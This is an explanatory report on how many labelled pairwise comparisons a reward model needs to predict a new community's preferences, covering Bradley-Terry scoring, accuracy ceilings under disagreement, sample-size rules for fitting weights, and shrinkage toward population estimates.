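# How many labelled comparisons a reward model needs to predict a group's preferences

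## What a reward model learns from a group's comparisons

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for the response. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models as a stand-in for human judgement because training involves more responses than people could score by hand. In a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely.

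A reward model learns its scores from *comparisons*, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People often disagree, so a model trained on one group's comparisons may predict another group's choices badly. A group missing from the original data, such as a nation or an online community, can supply its own comparisons, but these take time to make. This report asks how many its members must supply before the model reliably predicts their further choices.

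### From choices to scores

Developers collect comparisons and not ratings because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes in its account of reward models, people often find them easier and make them more reliably. The price is that a comparison contains no score. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model supplies the link. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

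The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, a score gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, a point made in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A score of 4.2 therefore means something only in comparison with another score.

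Developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer that outputs a single number, the score r. They then adjust the parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. A comparison adds 0.31 to this sum if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

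This is logistic regression on score differences, which generally needs many examples when it has many free parameters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a dataset of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated, for one series of general-purpose reward models, which is more than any single community will produce.

### Why one model for everyone fails

The formula depends on the two responses but not on who is choosing between them, so it assumes that one scoring function underlies everyone's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between annotators among the ways real data violate that assumption.

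*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which 51% of the audience prefer one response to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell people apart can either always give the majority's favourite, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or give the first response 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

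Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a single model that fits this audience perfectly will put the two scores about 0.04 apart, because sigmoid(0.04) is 51%. The gap would be the same if every member of the audience were nearly indifferent and picked almost at random, so it doesn't show whether people have firm, opposite tastes or hardly care. If their tastes are firm, a model given each chooser's identity could be right every time, but a model without that information can be right at most 51% of the time, however much data it has.

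Disagreement does more harm when it is about a trait that comes up in many prompts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a population in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. A model fitted to the average favours directness, so it goes against the preference of the same 40% wherever the trait matters.

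Training a separate model for each group is not a good default. Barreto and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which everyone has the same preferences. In that case, a model that distinguishes between people cannot outperform one that does not, and it may need more training examples to reach the same error because it has more to estimate. The value of collecting a group's comparisons therefore depends on how much that group differs from everyone else, which nobody knows beforehand.

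### Two parts and two budgets

A reward model trained only on a few dozen comparisons from a new group does not predict that group's preferences well. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for single users, where a separate model for each user overfits (it memorises the few examples and predicts new ones badly), while one shared model misses how users differ.

The usual solution is to split the reward model's parameters into two parts. The *shared part* is learned from everyone's comparisons and is the same for every group. The *group-specific part* is a small set of numbers for each group. In one design, which Barreto and colleagues propose, the shared part measures a list of features in a response, and the group-specific part gives each feature a weight. The response's score is the weighted sum of its features.

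In a simplified example, the shared part has only two features, directness and caution. Real learned features don't have such clear names. Response A measures 2 on directness and 1 on caution, and response B measures 1 and 3. A group that cares only about directness has weights 1 and 0, so A leads by 1 and the model predicts that its members choose A 73% of the time. A group that cares only about caution has weights 0 and 1, so A trails by 2 and the prediction falls to 12%. The measurements are the same for both groups, so a new group's choices only have to reveal two weights. This is why a few comparisons might be enough, even though a general model was trained on 40 million.

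The split creates two separate budgets:

- *Training comparisons* come from other people and fit the shared part. They are plentiful, and developers pay for them once.
- *Adaptation comparisons* come from the new group and fit only the group-specific part. Their number is written n.

Training a shared model can use thousands of times as many examples as adapting it to one person. Barreto and colleagues trained on a dataset with 60,829 examples, then adapted their model to each new simulated user with as few as 10. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) describes a similar method for learning a researcher's taste in papers, which freezes what it has learned about the population and updates only the researcher's personal state from that person's choices.

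A group or user is *unseen* if it contributed nothing to training the shared part. Cai and colleagues use the word this way for users who are absent from training and later provide a few comparisons of their own. The number in question here is n for an unseen group. The training budget still matters, because weights can only recombine existing features. If a community cares about religious propriety, for example, and no feature in the shared part responds to it, more adaptation comparisons will not add one while the shared part stays frozen.

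### What n comparisons buy

The standard measure is *held-out accuracy*. Before fitting the model, the experimenter sets aside some of the group's comparisons. After fitting, the experimenter counts how often the model scores the chosen response higher in these comparisons. If it does so in 130 of 200, accuracy is 65%. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a correct prediction counts the same whether the gap is 0.01 or 3. For that reason *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking calibration as well, that is, whether people choose a response about 73% of the time when the model gives it a 73% chance of being chosen.

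When a reward model predicts 65% of a new group's choices, most of the 15-point gain over guessing usually comes from preferences the group shares with other people. People tend to prefer answers that address the question and make sense, and a model can learn that from anyone's comparisons. Cai and colleagues ran tests on PRISM, a dataset in which some 1,500 participants from 75 countries judged chatbot responses. A single model that ignored who was choosing predicted 64.2% of unseen users' choices without any comparisons from them.

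A *population baseline* is a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons without regard to who gave them. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), each user's weights are the sum of a population term and a personal deviation. Setting every deviation to zero leaves the population baseline, and the difference in accuracy between the full model and this baseline is what the personal terms contribute.

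Experimenters sometimes compare with a weaker reference, an off-the-shelf reward model from another developer that was not trained on the dataset. Two of these reached 59.5% and 60.1% on the same unseen PRISM users. A personalised model with an accuracy of 63% would beat both by about three points but still fall one point below the population baseline. Its users would have labelled comparisons and received worse predictions than the baseline gives without any labels from them. The useful measure is therefore how far the adapted model exceeds the population baseline after n comparisons, and accuracy above 50% is a poor guide to that margin.

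A *learning curve* plots held-out accuracy against n. If fitting starts from the population's weights, the curve starts at the baseline when n is 0. Accuracy can then fall below the baseline before it rises, because five choices, for example, are a noisy sample, and the model may fit the noise. As n grows, the curve flattens towards the *accuracy ceiling*, the highest accuracy any model could reach given that group members disagree and people answer inconsistently.

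How fast the curve rises depends partly on the pairs. If every plausible group would choose the same response from a pair, this group's choice doesn't help identify its weights. An *informative pair* is one on which plausible groups are likely to choose differently. The model may learn less from twenty obvious pairs than from five informative ones.

A flat curve is harder to interpret than a rising one, because the group's preferences may not differ from the population's, or the method may be too weak to detect the difference. Eldagla and colleagues distinguish these cases by inserting a known preference, called a *planted signal*, into the data and checking that the method can find it. If the method finds the planted preference but nothing in the real data, it can detect preferences of that kind with that amount of data, though it could still have missed a weaker one.

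### From single users to groups

Most experiments on adaptation concern single users. *LoRe* (2025), which several later studies use for comparison, adapts to individuals, as do the methods of Cai and colleagues and of Eldagla and colleagues. The main study of groups of more than one person is older. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) adapted language models to 22 demographic groups in the United States and to 14 countries. It defines a *group* as any collection of agents, so a single user counts as a group of one.

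The mathematics is the same for a group as for one person, since the reward model is a set of weights in both cases. A group's data are harder to work with because the comparisons come from several people, and those people disagree with each other.

Internal disagreement can be large even in groups that sound homogeneous. *Whose Gold?*, a 2026 study of annotator pools, reports that two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time, in a corpus where a tie was also a possible verdict.<br>

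That disagreement limits how accurately any model can predict the group's answers. If 70% of a group prefer response A, a model that always predicts A for this pair is right 70% of the time, and no amount of adaptation can improve on that. Each comparison is also weaker evidence of the majority's preference, because 30% of the group's answers on that pair will go against it. A single user can be inconsistent too, but a group can split this way even when every member's preference is consistent.

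What a reward model learns also depends on who makes the comparisons. Twenty comparisons from one member describe the group only as far as that member is typical of it. One comparison from each of twenty members covers the group better but gives very little information about any one of them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) treats a similar case mathematically, in which the examples for an unseen "human type" come from several users. Its guarantee of correct adaptation holds in the limit as the number of users grows, and it relies on a signal of how strong each preference is, which a comparison alone does not provide.

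Zhao and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by using opinion surveys. For each question, they gave the model the share of a group's respondents who chose each answer. A 51/49 split would appear in such data as 0.51 and 0.49, whereas a single comparison would record only one person's choice of A or B. Each survey item therefore summarizes many people's answers, so one survey item is not equivalent to one comparison.

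Existing comparison data often cannot show how divided a group is. Each conversation in PRISM belongs to one participant, as *Whose Gold?* notes, so no two people judge the same pair. An experimenter can pool the participants from one country and fit weights to their comparisons, but cannot directly check how much two of them would have agreed on a given pair.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that coarse groups can hide real differences among their members, while very fine ones leave too little data in each. Wu and Bodhwani's survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), notes that each further demographic division, such as by age and then by religion, leaves fewer observations per group. It also cautions that predicting individuals accurately does not establish that a system represents a population. A result such as "30 comparisons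 were enough for a new user" is therefore only a starting point for a group, because the group's 30 comparisons may come from 30 people who disagree.

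## Setting the standard for a reliable prediction

When members of a group disagree, "predicting the group's preferences" can mean several things, and some of them take far more comparisons than others. Suppose a community splits 80/20 on half of all pairs and 55/45 on the rest, and a reward model picks the more popular side of every pair but always gives that side a 95% chance of being chosen. The model is finished if its developer wanted it to predict the majority's choice, but badly wrong if the developer wanted it to predict the share of members who would choose each side.

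### Three targets

One possible target is the *majority's choice*, the side more than half the group's members would take if they all judged the pair. This suits a chatbot that must give the whole community one answer. The natural metric is accuracy, on which the model scores 100%.

A developer who wants to know how divided the community is needs the *share* of members on each side. The metric is then a distance between the predicted and actual distributions, as in the alignment score that researchers use with survey data. With two options, the simplest distance is the gap between the predicted and actual shares for one option. The model is 15 points off on the 80/20 pairs and 40 points off on the others, an average error of 27.5 points.

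The third target is the *choice of a randomly drawn member*. Held-out accuracy measures this when the test comparisons come from individual people, as they usually do. The model is right 80% of the time on half the pairs and 55% on the rest, so it scores 67.5%. Its predictions carry 95% confidence, so this target also needs a calibration check.

Calibration alone isn't enough. If the two responses appear in random order, a model that gives every pair a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Developers fit the model by minimising the average of −log(probability given to the actual choice), which penalises both poor calibration and uninformative predictions. Constant 50% predictions score 0.69, and a model that predicts the true shares scores 0.59. The overconfident model scores 1.01, worse than constant 50% predictions, even though it favours the response the majority prefers in every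 pair.

| Target | Metric | Best possible | The 95%-sure model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Share on each side | Average gap between shares | 0 points | 27.5 points |
| Random member's choice | Accuracy, with calibration | 67.5% | 67.5%, while claiming 95% |

The available data often determine which target a developer can test. GlobalOpinionQA, a survey dataset that Wu and Bodhwani describe, records how opinion in each nation divided on each question, so developers can use it to test predictions of those shares. PRISM has one annotator per prompt, so they can use it to test only predictions of individual choices.

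The choice of target also affects when a developer can stop collecting comparisons. A weaker model that gets every 80/20 pair right and guesses on the 55/45 pairs would name the majority's side 75% of the time, so a developer who demands 90% must keep collecting. The extra comparisons would all go towards the 55/45 pairs, where 45 in every 100 answers go against the majority. The same model would predict a random member's choice 65% of the time, only 2.5 points below the best possible score, so a developer with that target could reasonably stop.

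### The accuracy ceiling

If a share p of the group prefers response A, always predicting A is right with probability p and always predicting B with probability 1 − p. Predicting A with probability q is right with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which lies between those values, so mixing doesn't help. The best a model can do on this pair is the larger of the two, and over many pairs

accuracy ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p).

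In the example, the limit is (0.80 + 0.55) / 2 = 67.5%. It applies to any model whose input identifies the group but not which member is choosing.

Asking five members about each pair and using their majority vote as the label raises the ceiling but does not remove it. Five votes give the group's true majority 94% of the time on the 80/20 pairs, but only 59% of the time on the 55/45 pairs. A model that predicted the true majority on every pair would still disagree with almost a quarter of the labels. On a 55/45 pair, accuracy rises slowly with panel size, to about 69% with 25 votes and about 84% with 101. Each vote also counts as a comparison, so 50 comparisons yield only ten five-vote labels.

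A majority can also depend on which members are counted. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When they removed the annotators who rated similar prompts most inconsistently, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, so their answers did not cancel out.

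Small panels also make the measured ceiling too high. If ten people answer by tossing coins, the larger side gets 62% of the votes on average, so the formula gives a ceiling of 62% even though there is nothing to predict. This bias affects ceilings measured with Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from five countries that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It is one of the few sources with several judgements of the same pair. At least ten annotators responded to 2,582 of its prompts, but the bias is still large with ten.

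The rate at which two members agree doesn't have this bias. On a pair with share p, two randomly drawn members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If a is the average of this probability over all pairs, the ceiling is at least a and at most (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2, reaching the upper limit only when every pair is equally divisive. In the example, a is 59%, which puts the ceiling between 59% and 72%. The agreement rate is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling, and a model that beats it doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

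### Agreement in real data

Even specialists disagree a lot. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports, had three annotators with PhD-level training independently rank the reports for each task. Their initial agreement was 63%. It rose to about 85% after they discussed their differences, and the researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved. Such discussion raises the highest accuracy a reward model can reach, but it also changes what the model predicts, because the labels now record what people settle on together rather than what each would choose alone.

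Averages over a large group can be stable even when its members are hard to predict. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected comparisons of chatbot responses with differently placed advertisements, split the data into random halves, and estimated placement preferences in each half. The reliability was 0.975 with the advertisements labelled and 0.966 without labels. The researchers caution that these figures are not a ceiling on performance. A reliability near 1 means that a new sample would show much the same overall preference for a placement, which can be true even if people split 55/45 on every pair.

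For a single user, p is the chance that the same person would choose A again, so the ceiling depends on how consistently that person chooses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal memories. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% when they had originally called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

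If the two answers are independent draws with the same p, agreement of 68% puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%. This estimate is rough because seventy-five answers from ten people leave a margin of at least ten points either way, and a participant who answered "about the same" the second time counted as inconsistent. The researchers then tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs, where it reached 72.8%. The model may not have reached its limit, because by the same formula a retest rate of 73.9% means the ceiling could be as high as 85%.

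People are inconsistent within a single sitting too. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 returning PRISM participants talked with four models at once, then both rated and ranked the four conversations. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. The rank correlation was 0.57, which means the two methods put roughly 78% of pairs in the same order. Participants judged whole conversations they had just had, so agreement between judgments made on separate days might well be lower.

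Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which a PRISM annotator had rated two near-identical exchanges. In 136 of them, or 19.9%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. A rating can move by 15 points without reversing a comparison, so the 19.9% isn't an error rate for comparisons. These results do suggest that the ceiling on accuracy depends on the material as much as on the people. Most people have no preference between replies to a trivial greeting, so a developer who fills the test set with such comparisons lowers the ceiling for everyone. Choosing more consistent group members in advance is harder than avoiding these comparisons, because demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in Ghafouri and colleagues' PluriHarms data.

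### Whether the group has preferences of its own

Adapting a reward model to a group can raise accuracy only on pairs where most of the group prefers the response that the population baseline did not predict. If 60% of the population and 75% of the group prefer response A, the baseline and a perfectly adapted model both predict A and score the same. On a pair where the group splits 60/40 against the baseline's prediction, switching the prediction gains 20 points. If one pair in ten is like this and the baseline matches the group's majority on the rest, perfect adaptation gains 2 points overall. A developer who wants to predict the share of the group that prefers each response has more to gain, because the difference between 60% and 75% then counts as well.

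Most of the evidence suggests that people within familiar groups have very mixed preferences. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses to each, some of them written to express opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reason. In every country, preferences centred on the balanced responses, but substantial numbers of people leaned in each direction, so a person's country would not reveal which way they leaned. National averages could still differ, though, and even a modest difference could flip the majority on closely divided pairs of responses.

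*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compared ways of describing the people who rate text. A language model inferred a short description of each rater's values from their earlier answers, and these descriptions carried more usable information than demographics did. Clustering raters by these descriptions also explained more than grouping them by the most predictive demographic traits. This is evidence of real differences between people that demographic labels mostly miss.

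*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) studied a related task, in which Americans labelled social media posts about elections, a subject on which political groups might be expected to differ sharply. It reports Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. For a yes/no label, the square of V is the share of the variance that group membership explains. V was 0.07 between political affiliation and the label "conspiracy", or about 0.5% of the variance. The largest value, between ideology and the label "speculation", was 0.27, or about 7%. If two equal-sized groups compared a pair of responses on which the population as a whole splits evenly, a V of 0.07 would mean that 53.5% of one group and 46.5% of the other preferred response A, so knowing the group would raise accuracy by 3.5 points. With a V of 0.27, the gain would be 13.5 points.

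Combining demographic traits doesn't obviously help predict preferences. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) examined how often people in different demographic groups called two models' answers a tie. In its American data, the tie rate for combinations such as age and ethnicity differed by at most 2.0 percentage points from what the separate traits predicted. This is only indirect evidence, because tie rates measure how often people choose an answer, not which one they choose.

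Eldagla and colleagues ran the test closest to reward modelling, using PRISM and Community Alignment, but they studied individuals rather than groups. Weights fitted to one user predicted that user's held-out choices no better than weights fitted to another user chosen at random. In artificial data with planted differences between users, a user's own weights had a 40-point advantage. If nationality or age strongly shaped choices in the two real datasets, a user's own weights should have picked up some of that effect.

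Groups may still have preferences of their own despite this result. Eldagla and colleagues did not fit weights to demographic groups, and a difference too small to detect in one person's comparisons might appear in the pooled comparisons of a hundred compatriots. They also kept only English-language comparisons from Community Alignment, which removes much of the contrast between its five countries. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a rival dataset, describes PRISM as heavily Western and too small to train a separate adaptor for each country. Zhang and colleagues found that PRISM's response pairs hardly differ in the values they express. Even when an automated judge consistently labelled those pairs in favour of, for example, traditional values, standard training methods failed to learn the preference.

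*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), however, studied how closely language models' values match those of individual Europeans, and found that country and social background together explain a substantial part of the variation between people. Its scores reflect stated values, though, and people who differ about religion or family may still choose the same answer to a question about travel.

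A demographic or national group probably differs only slightly from the population on everyday prompts, and perhaps much more on prompts about contested values. Where the difference is close to zero, a properly fitted model will converge on the population baseline no matter how many comparisons the group supplies. A community defined by a shared outlook, such as a religious order or a profession, may be more distinctive than an age bracket, but the studies above did not test such communities.

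### Writing the standard down

A usable standard has four parts, and the developer should fix them before collecting any comparisons:

- *The target*, together with the kind of prompts and responses it covers, because both the ceiling and the group's distinctiveness change with the material.
- *The minimum gain* over the population baseline. If the baseline predicts 64% of members' choices and the ceiling is 67.5%, there are 3.5 points to win, and no number of comparisons will deliver 5.
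- *The confidence level*, meaning how sure the developer must be that the gain is not an accident of which members and pairs were in the test; a stricter level requires a larger test set.
- *A floor for the worst-served group*, since an average can hide losses. If 80% of members get predictions that are 5 points better and 20% get predictions that are 5 points worse, the average still rises by 3 points.

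*AltRA-Test* (2026), a procedure for deciding whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, includes a floor of this type. A model can pass on the pooled annotations while misrepresenting a small group, so the paper proposes running the test separately in each group and requiring the model to pass in all of them. Every group must then supply a minimum number of annotations per item.

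Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, present a method that chooses responses for several overlapping groups at once, using one comparison per person. For each group, they prove a bound on how strongly its members could, on average, prefer some other fixed way of choosing responses. With enough data, the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93% of the satisfaction that the best fixed choice for that group would have given it. A method that ignored groups gave its worst-served group about 78%.

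For the community in the example, the standard might require the adapted model to predict a randomly drawn member's choice at least 2 percentage points more often than the population baseline, with 95% confidence, on new pairs about the community's topics. It would also require the model to do at least as well as the baseline for both newcomers and long-standing members.

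## Estimating the number before collecting anything

Once a developer has set the standard a reward model must meet, they can roughly estimate by hand how many comparisons it will need. The number depends mostly on how much about the group is unknown. A couple of dozen well-chosen comparisons may be enough to tell which of two familiar kinds of community the group is, while the estimate for fitting a model's 32 weights from scratch is many hundreds. The calculations below give planning figures, and each relies on assumptions that real groups will violate to some degree.

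### Telling two known kinds of group apart

Suppose every community is either direct or cautious, and the developer already has a good reward model for each kind. On informative pairs, members of a direct community choose the blunter response 70% of the time and members of a cautious one 30% of the time. The developer asks an odd number n of a community's members about one such pair each, then uses the direct model if most choose the blunter response and the cautious model otherwise.

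For a direct community this goes wrong when most of the answers favour the milder response. The probability is the sum, over every k above n/2, of

C(n, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. By symmetry a cautious community has the same error rate. With the right model the developer predicts 70% of choices on new informative pairs, and with the wrong one 30%, so expected accuracy on those pairs is 70% minus 0.4 times the error rate.

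| Informative comparisons | Chance of picking the wrong kind | Accuracy on new informative pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 58% |
| 5 | 16% | 63% |
| 9 | 10% | 66% |
| 17 | 4% | 68% |
| 31 | 1% | 70% |

The top row assumes that the two kinds are equally common, so that the population baseline can only guess on these pairs.

Pairs drawn at random are less useful. If only one in five is informative, and both kinds of community choose alike on the rest, a developer needs about 85 pairs on average to get 17 informative ones, and about 120 to be 95% sure of getting them. The overall gain is also smaller, because a gain of 18 points on a fifth of the pairs is under 4 points across all of them.

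A small average gain takes far fewer comparisons. With three informative comparisons, or about 15 random ones, the overall gain averages 2.3 points, which would seem to satisfy a two-point standard. But 22% of communities would get the wrong model, and their accuracy on informative pairs would drop from 50% to 30%. Most of the remaining comparisons are needed to reduce the share of communities that get the wrong model.

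Halving the two kinds' distance from an even split roughly quadruples the number of informative comparisons needed. If they split 60/40 and 40/60, reaching a 4% error rate takes about 73 informative comparisons instead of 17, and at 55/45 and 45/55 it takes about 300.

The calculation also assumes that each answer comes from a different, randomly chosen member. If most of a community prefers direct answers but 30% firmly prefer cautious ones, and one person supplies all 17 comparisons, the chance of error is still close to 30%.

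Predicting preferences takes many more comparisons when nobody knows the types of user in advance. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) covers the case where users belong to r unknown types and compare items from a fixed list. Its algorithm recovers almost everyone's preferences from about r × max(m, u) × log m × log² u comparisons per type, where m is the number of items and u the number of users. With two equal types, 1,000 users and 1,000 items, that comes to roughly 1,300 comparisons per user. Bounds like this describe how the requirement grows, not its size in a particular case, so the figure is not a forecast. Still, the 17 comparisons above are enough only because somebody else has already done the work of discovering the two types.

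### Fitting d weights from scratch

Most groups won't match a ready-made type, so the developer has to fit weights on d frozen features for them. Barreto and colleagues point out that this is ordinary logistic regression. Statisticians have studied that problem for decades, and there is a simple rule for large n.

The rule concerns *log loss*, the average of −log(probability) that fitting minimises. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. The *excess* log loss is how much worse the fitted weights do on new comparisons than the best weights for that group would. A model that predicts 50% on pairs where the group really splits 60/40 has an excess of 0.02 nats. In the earlier example of a community that split 80/20 on half its pairs and 55/45 on the rest, knowing the true shares reduced log loss by only 0.10 nats compared with always predicting 50%, so an excess of 0.02 nats would lose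 a fifth of that improvement.

The rule is that

expected excess log loss ≈ d / (2n).

The log loss is shaped like a bowl with the best weights at the bottom. The fitted weights miss the bottom slightly because n answers are a noisy sample. If distance is scaled so that the bowl is equally steep in every direction, the squared miss in each direction averages 1/n, and the loss rises by half the squared miss. Each weight therefore adds an average of 1/(2n) to the loss, and d weights add d/(2n). *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) gives the formal version: if the model is correct and d stays fixed while n grows, 2n times the excess loss approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, whose mean is d.

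Setting d/(2n) equal to 0.02 gives n = 25d. Two weights need about 50 comparisons, eight need 200, and 32 need 800.

These figures are averages over many hypothetical samples, and a single group's sample can give a worse result. The chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom exceeds 5.99 5% of the time, so a developer who wants 95% confidence of staying under 0.02 nats with two weights needs about 150 comparisons, three times the average figure. With 32 weights, the developer needs about 1,150, less than 1.5 times the average figure for that many weights. The ratio is smaller because, with many weights, larger-than-average errors on some tend to be offset by smaller-than-average errors on others.

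The rule also implies that unaided fitting beats the population baseline on average only when n exceeds d/(2G), where G is how many nats the baseline loses on this group compared with the group's own best weights. If the baseline predicts 50% where the group splits 60/40, G is 0.02, and the break-even point is again 50 comparisons for a 2-weight model and 800 for a 32-weight model. If the group splits 55/45, G is only 0.005, and these rise to 200 and 3,200. In both examples, a few dozen comparisons are far too few to adapt a 32-weight model without other help.

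None of this converts directly into accuracy, which changes only when the favoured response does.

### Why the rule breaks when n is near d

With as many weights as comparisons, some choice of weights almost always ranks every pair the way the group did. Doubling those weights doubles every score gap, which moves the predicted probability of each of the group's choices closer to 1 and lowers the loss on the fitted comparisons. The loss keeps falling as the weights are scaled up, so no finite weights minimize it. On new comparisons, such a model predicts probabilities near 0 or 1, even when it is wrong.

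*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) works out how many comparisons, n, a model with d features needs for a finite fit to exist, when n and d are both large and the features follow a Gaussian distribution. If the answers are unrelated to the features, a finite fit almost never exists below n = 2d and almost always exists above it. If the features do predict the answers, the threshold is higher, because a strong preference makes the comparisons easier to separate perfectly.

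Chardon and colleagues quote an older formula that doesn't require n or d to be large. The chance that some set of weights fits every answer is at least the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The formula requires features that vary continuously, so that no pairs line up exactly. This lower bound is 2% with 10 comparisons and 2 weights, and 98% with 50 comparisons and 32 weights. A developer in the second case can expect no usable fit, whereas d/(2n) would suggest an excess of 0.32 nats.

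Even above the threshold, the fitted weights can still be too large. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 observations with 800 weights, and the fitted weights came out about 1.5 times too large. That is five observations per weight, and a common rule of thumb treats five or ten as reasonably safe. With this error, a score gap that should be 2 becomes 3, and the model predicts a 95% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred instead of 88%. This is a serious fault for predicting shares, but it doesn't matter much to a developer who only wants the majority's choice, because multiplying every weight by 1.5 changes no ranking.

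A target of 0.02 nats always requires 25 comparisons per weight, which is well above the range where the rule is least reliable. With a budget of 10 to 50 comparisons, though, the rule can be trusted only for one or two weights.

### Borrowing from other groups

Developers rarely fit a new group's weights from its answers alone. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the fitted weights finite however few answers there are. The penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which assumes before seeing any answers that the user's weights are probably small. If the prior is centred on the population's weights instead, the model starts from those weights and moves away only as answers come in.

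How fast should it move? Take one quantity, the share of a group's members who choose the blunter response on some class of pairs. Across groups this share averages μ, with variance τ². A new group supplies n answers, and its observed share y misses the truth with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance of a single answer. The developer's estimate is a compromise,

w × y + (1 − w) × μ,

and its expected squared error is

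w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ².

The left-hand term is the noise let in by trusting the group's own answers, and the other is the error from treating the group as average. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², and so

w = n / (n + k), where k = σ²/τ².

If everything is Gaussian, Bayes' rule gives the same weight. With k = 20, the group's own data gets half the weight after 20 comparisons, three quarters after 60 and 90% after 180. The remaining squared error is (1 − w)τ², so w is also the fraction of the baseline's squared error that adaptation removes.

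An estimate based on the group's answers alone has a squared error of σ²/n, which is larger than the baseline's τ² whenever n is below k. At ten comparisons with k = 20, the group's own average has twice the baseline's squared error, while the compromise has two thirds of the baseline's. This is why learning curves can dip below baseline performance at small n. A well-chosen prior avoids the dip on average.

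The trouble is that k is large exactly when adaptation has little to offer. A single answer of the A-or-B kind has a noise variance of nearly 0.25 when opinion is close to even, and the developer can't do much about that. What varies is τ, the spread between groups:

| Standard deviation of the share between groups | k, the comparisons needed for half the weight | Typical error before and after those comparisons |
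|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 5 | 20 → 14 points |
| 11 points | 20 | 11 → 7.8 points |
| 5 points | 99 | 5 → 3.5 points |
| 3.5 points | 203 | 3.5 → 2.5 points |

Groups that differ by 11 points need 20 comparisons each to gain about 3 points, while groups that differ by 5 points need five times as many to gain 1.5. The bottom row is plausible because it corresponds to the association of 0.07 in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*. The strongest association in that study, 0.27, would give a k of about 13, though both concern labels for social media posts.

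A developer can estimate k before approaching the new group if it has comparisons from enough other groups. Suppose each of those groups supplied 100 comparisons and their observed shares have a standard deviation of 12 points, or a variance of 0.0144. Sampling noise accounts for about 0.0024 of that variance. The remaining 0.0120 is the real variance between groups, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points and a k of about 20. Skipping the subtraction makes the groups look more different than they are. With only ten other groups, the estimate of the spread is imprecise. The bigger risk is that the new group is far more unusual than the others, in which case the formula will keep its estimate too close to the population's for too long.

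The noise variance also assumes one answer per member. In one of their proofs, Barreto and colleagues similarly split the variance of the average loss into variance within each rater, which shrinks as the rater supplies more examples, and variance between raters, which doesn't. Twenty answers from one person should therefore count as fewer than twenty in this formula.

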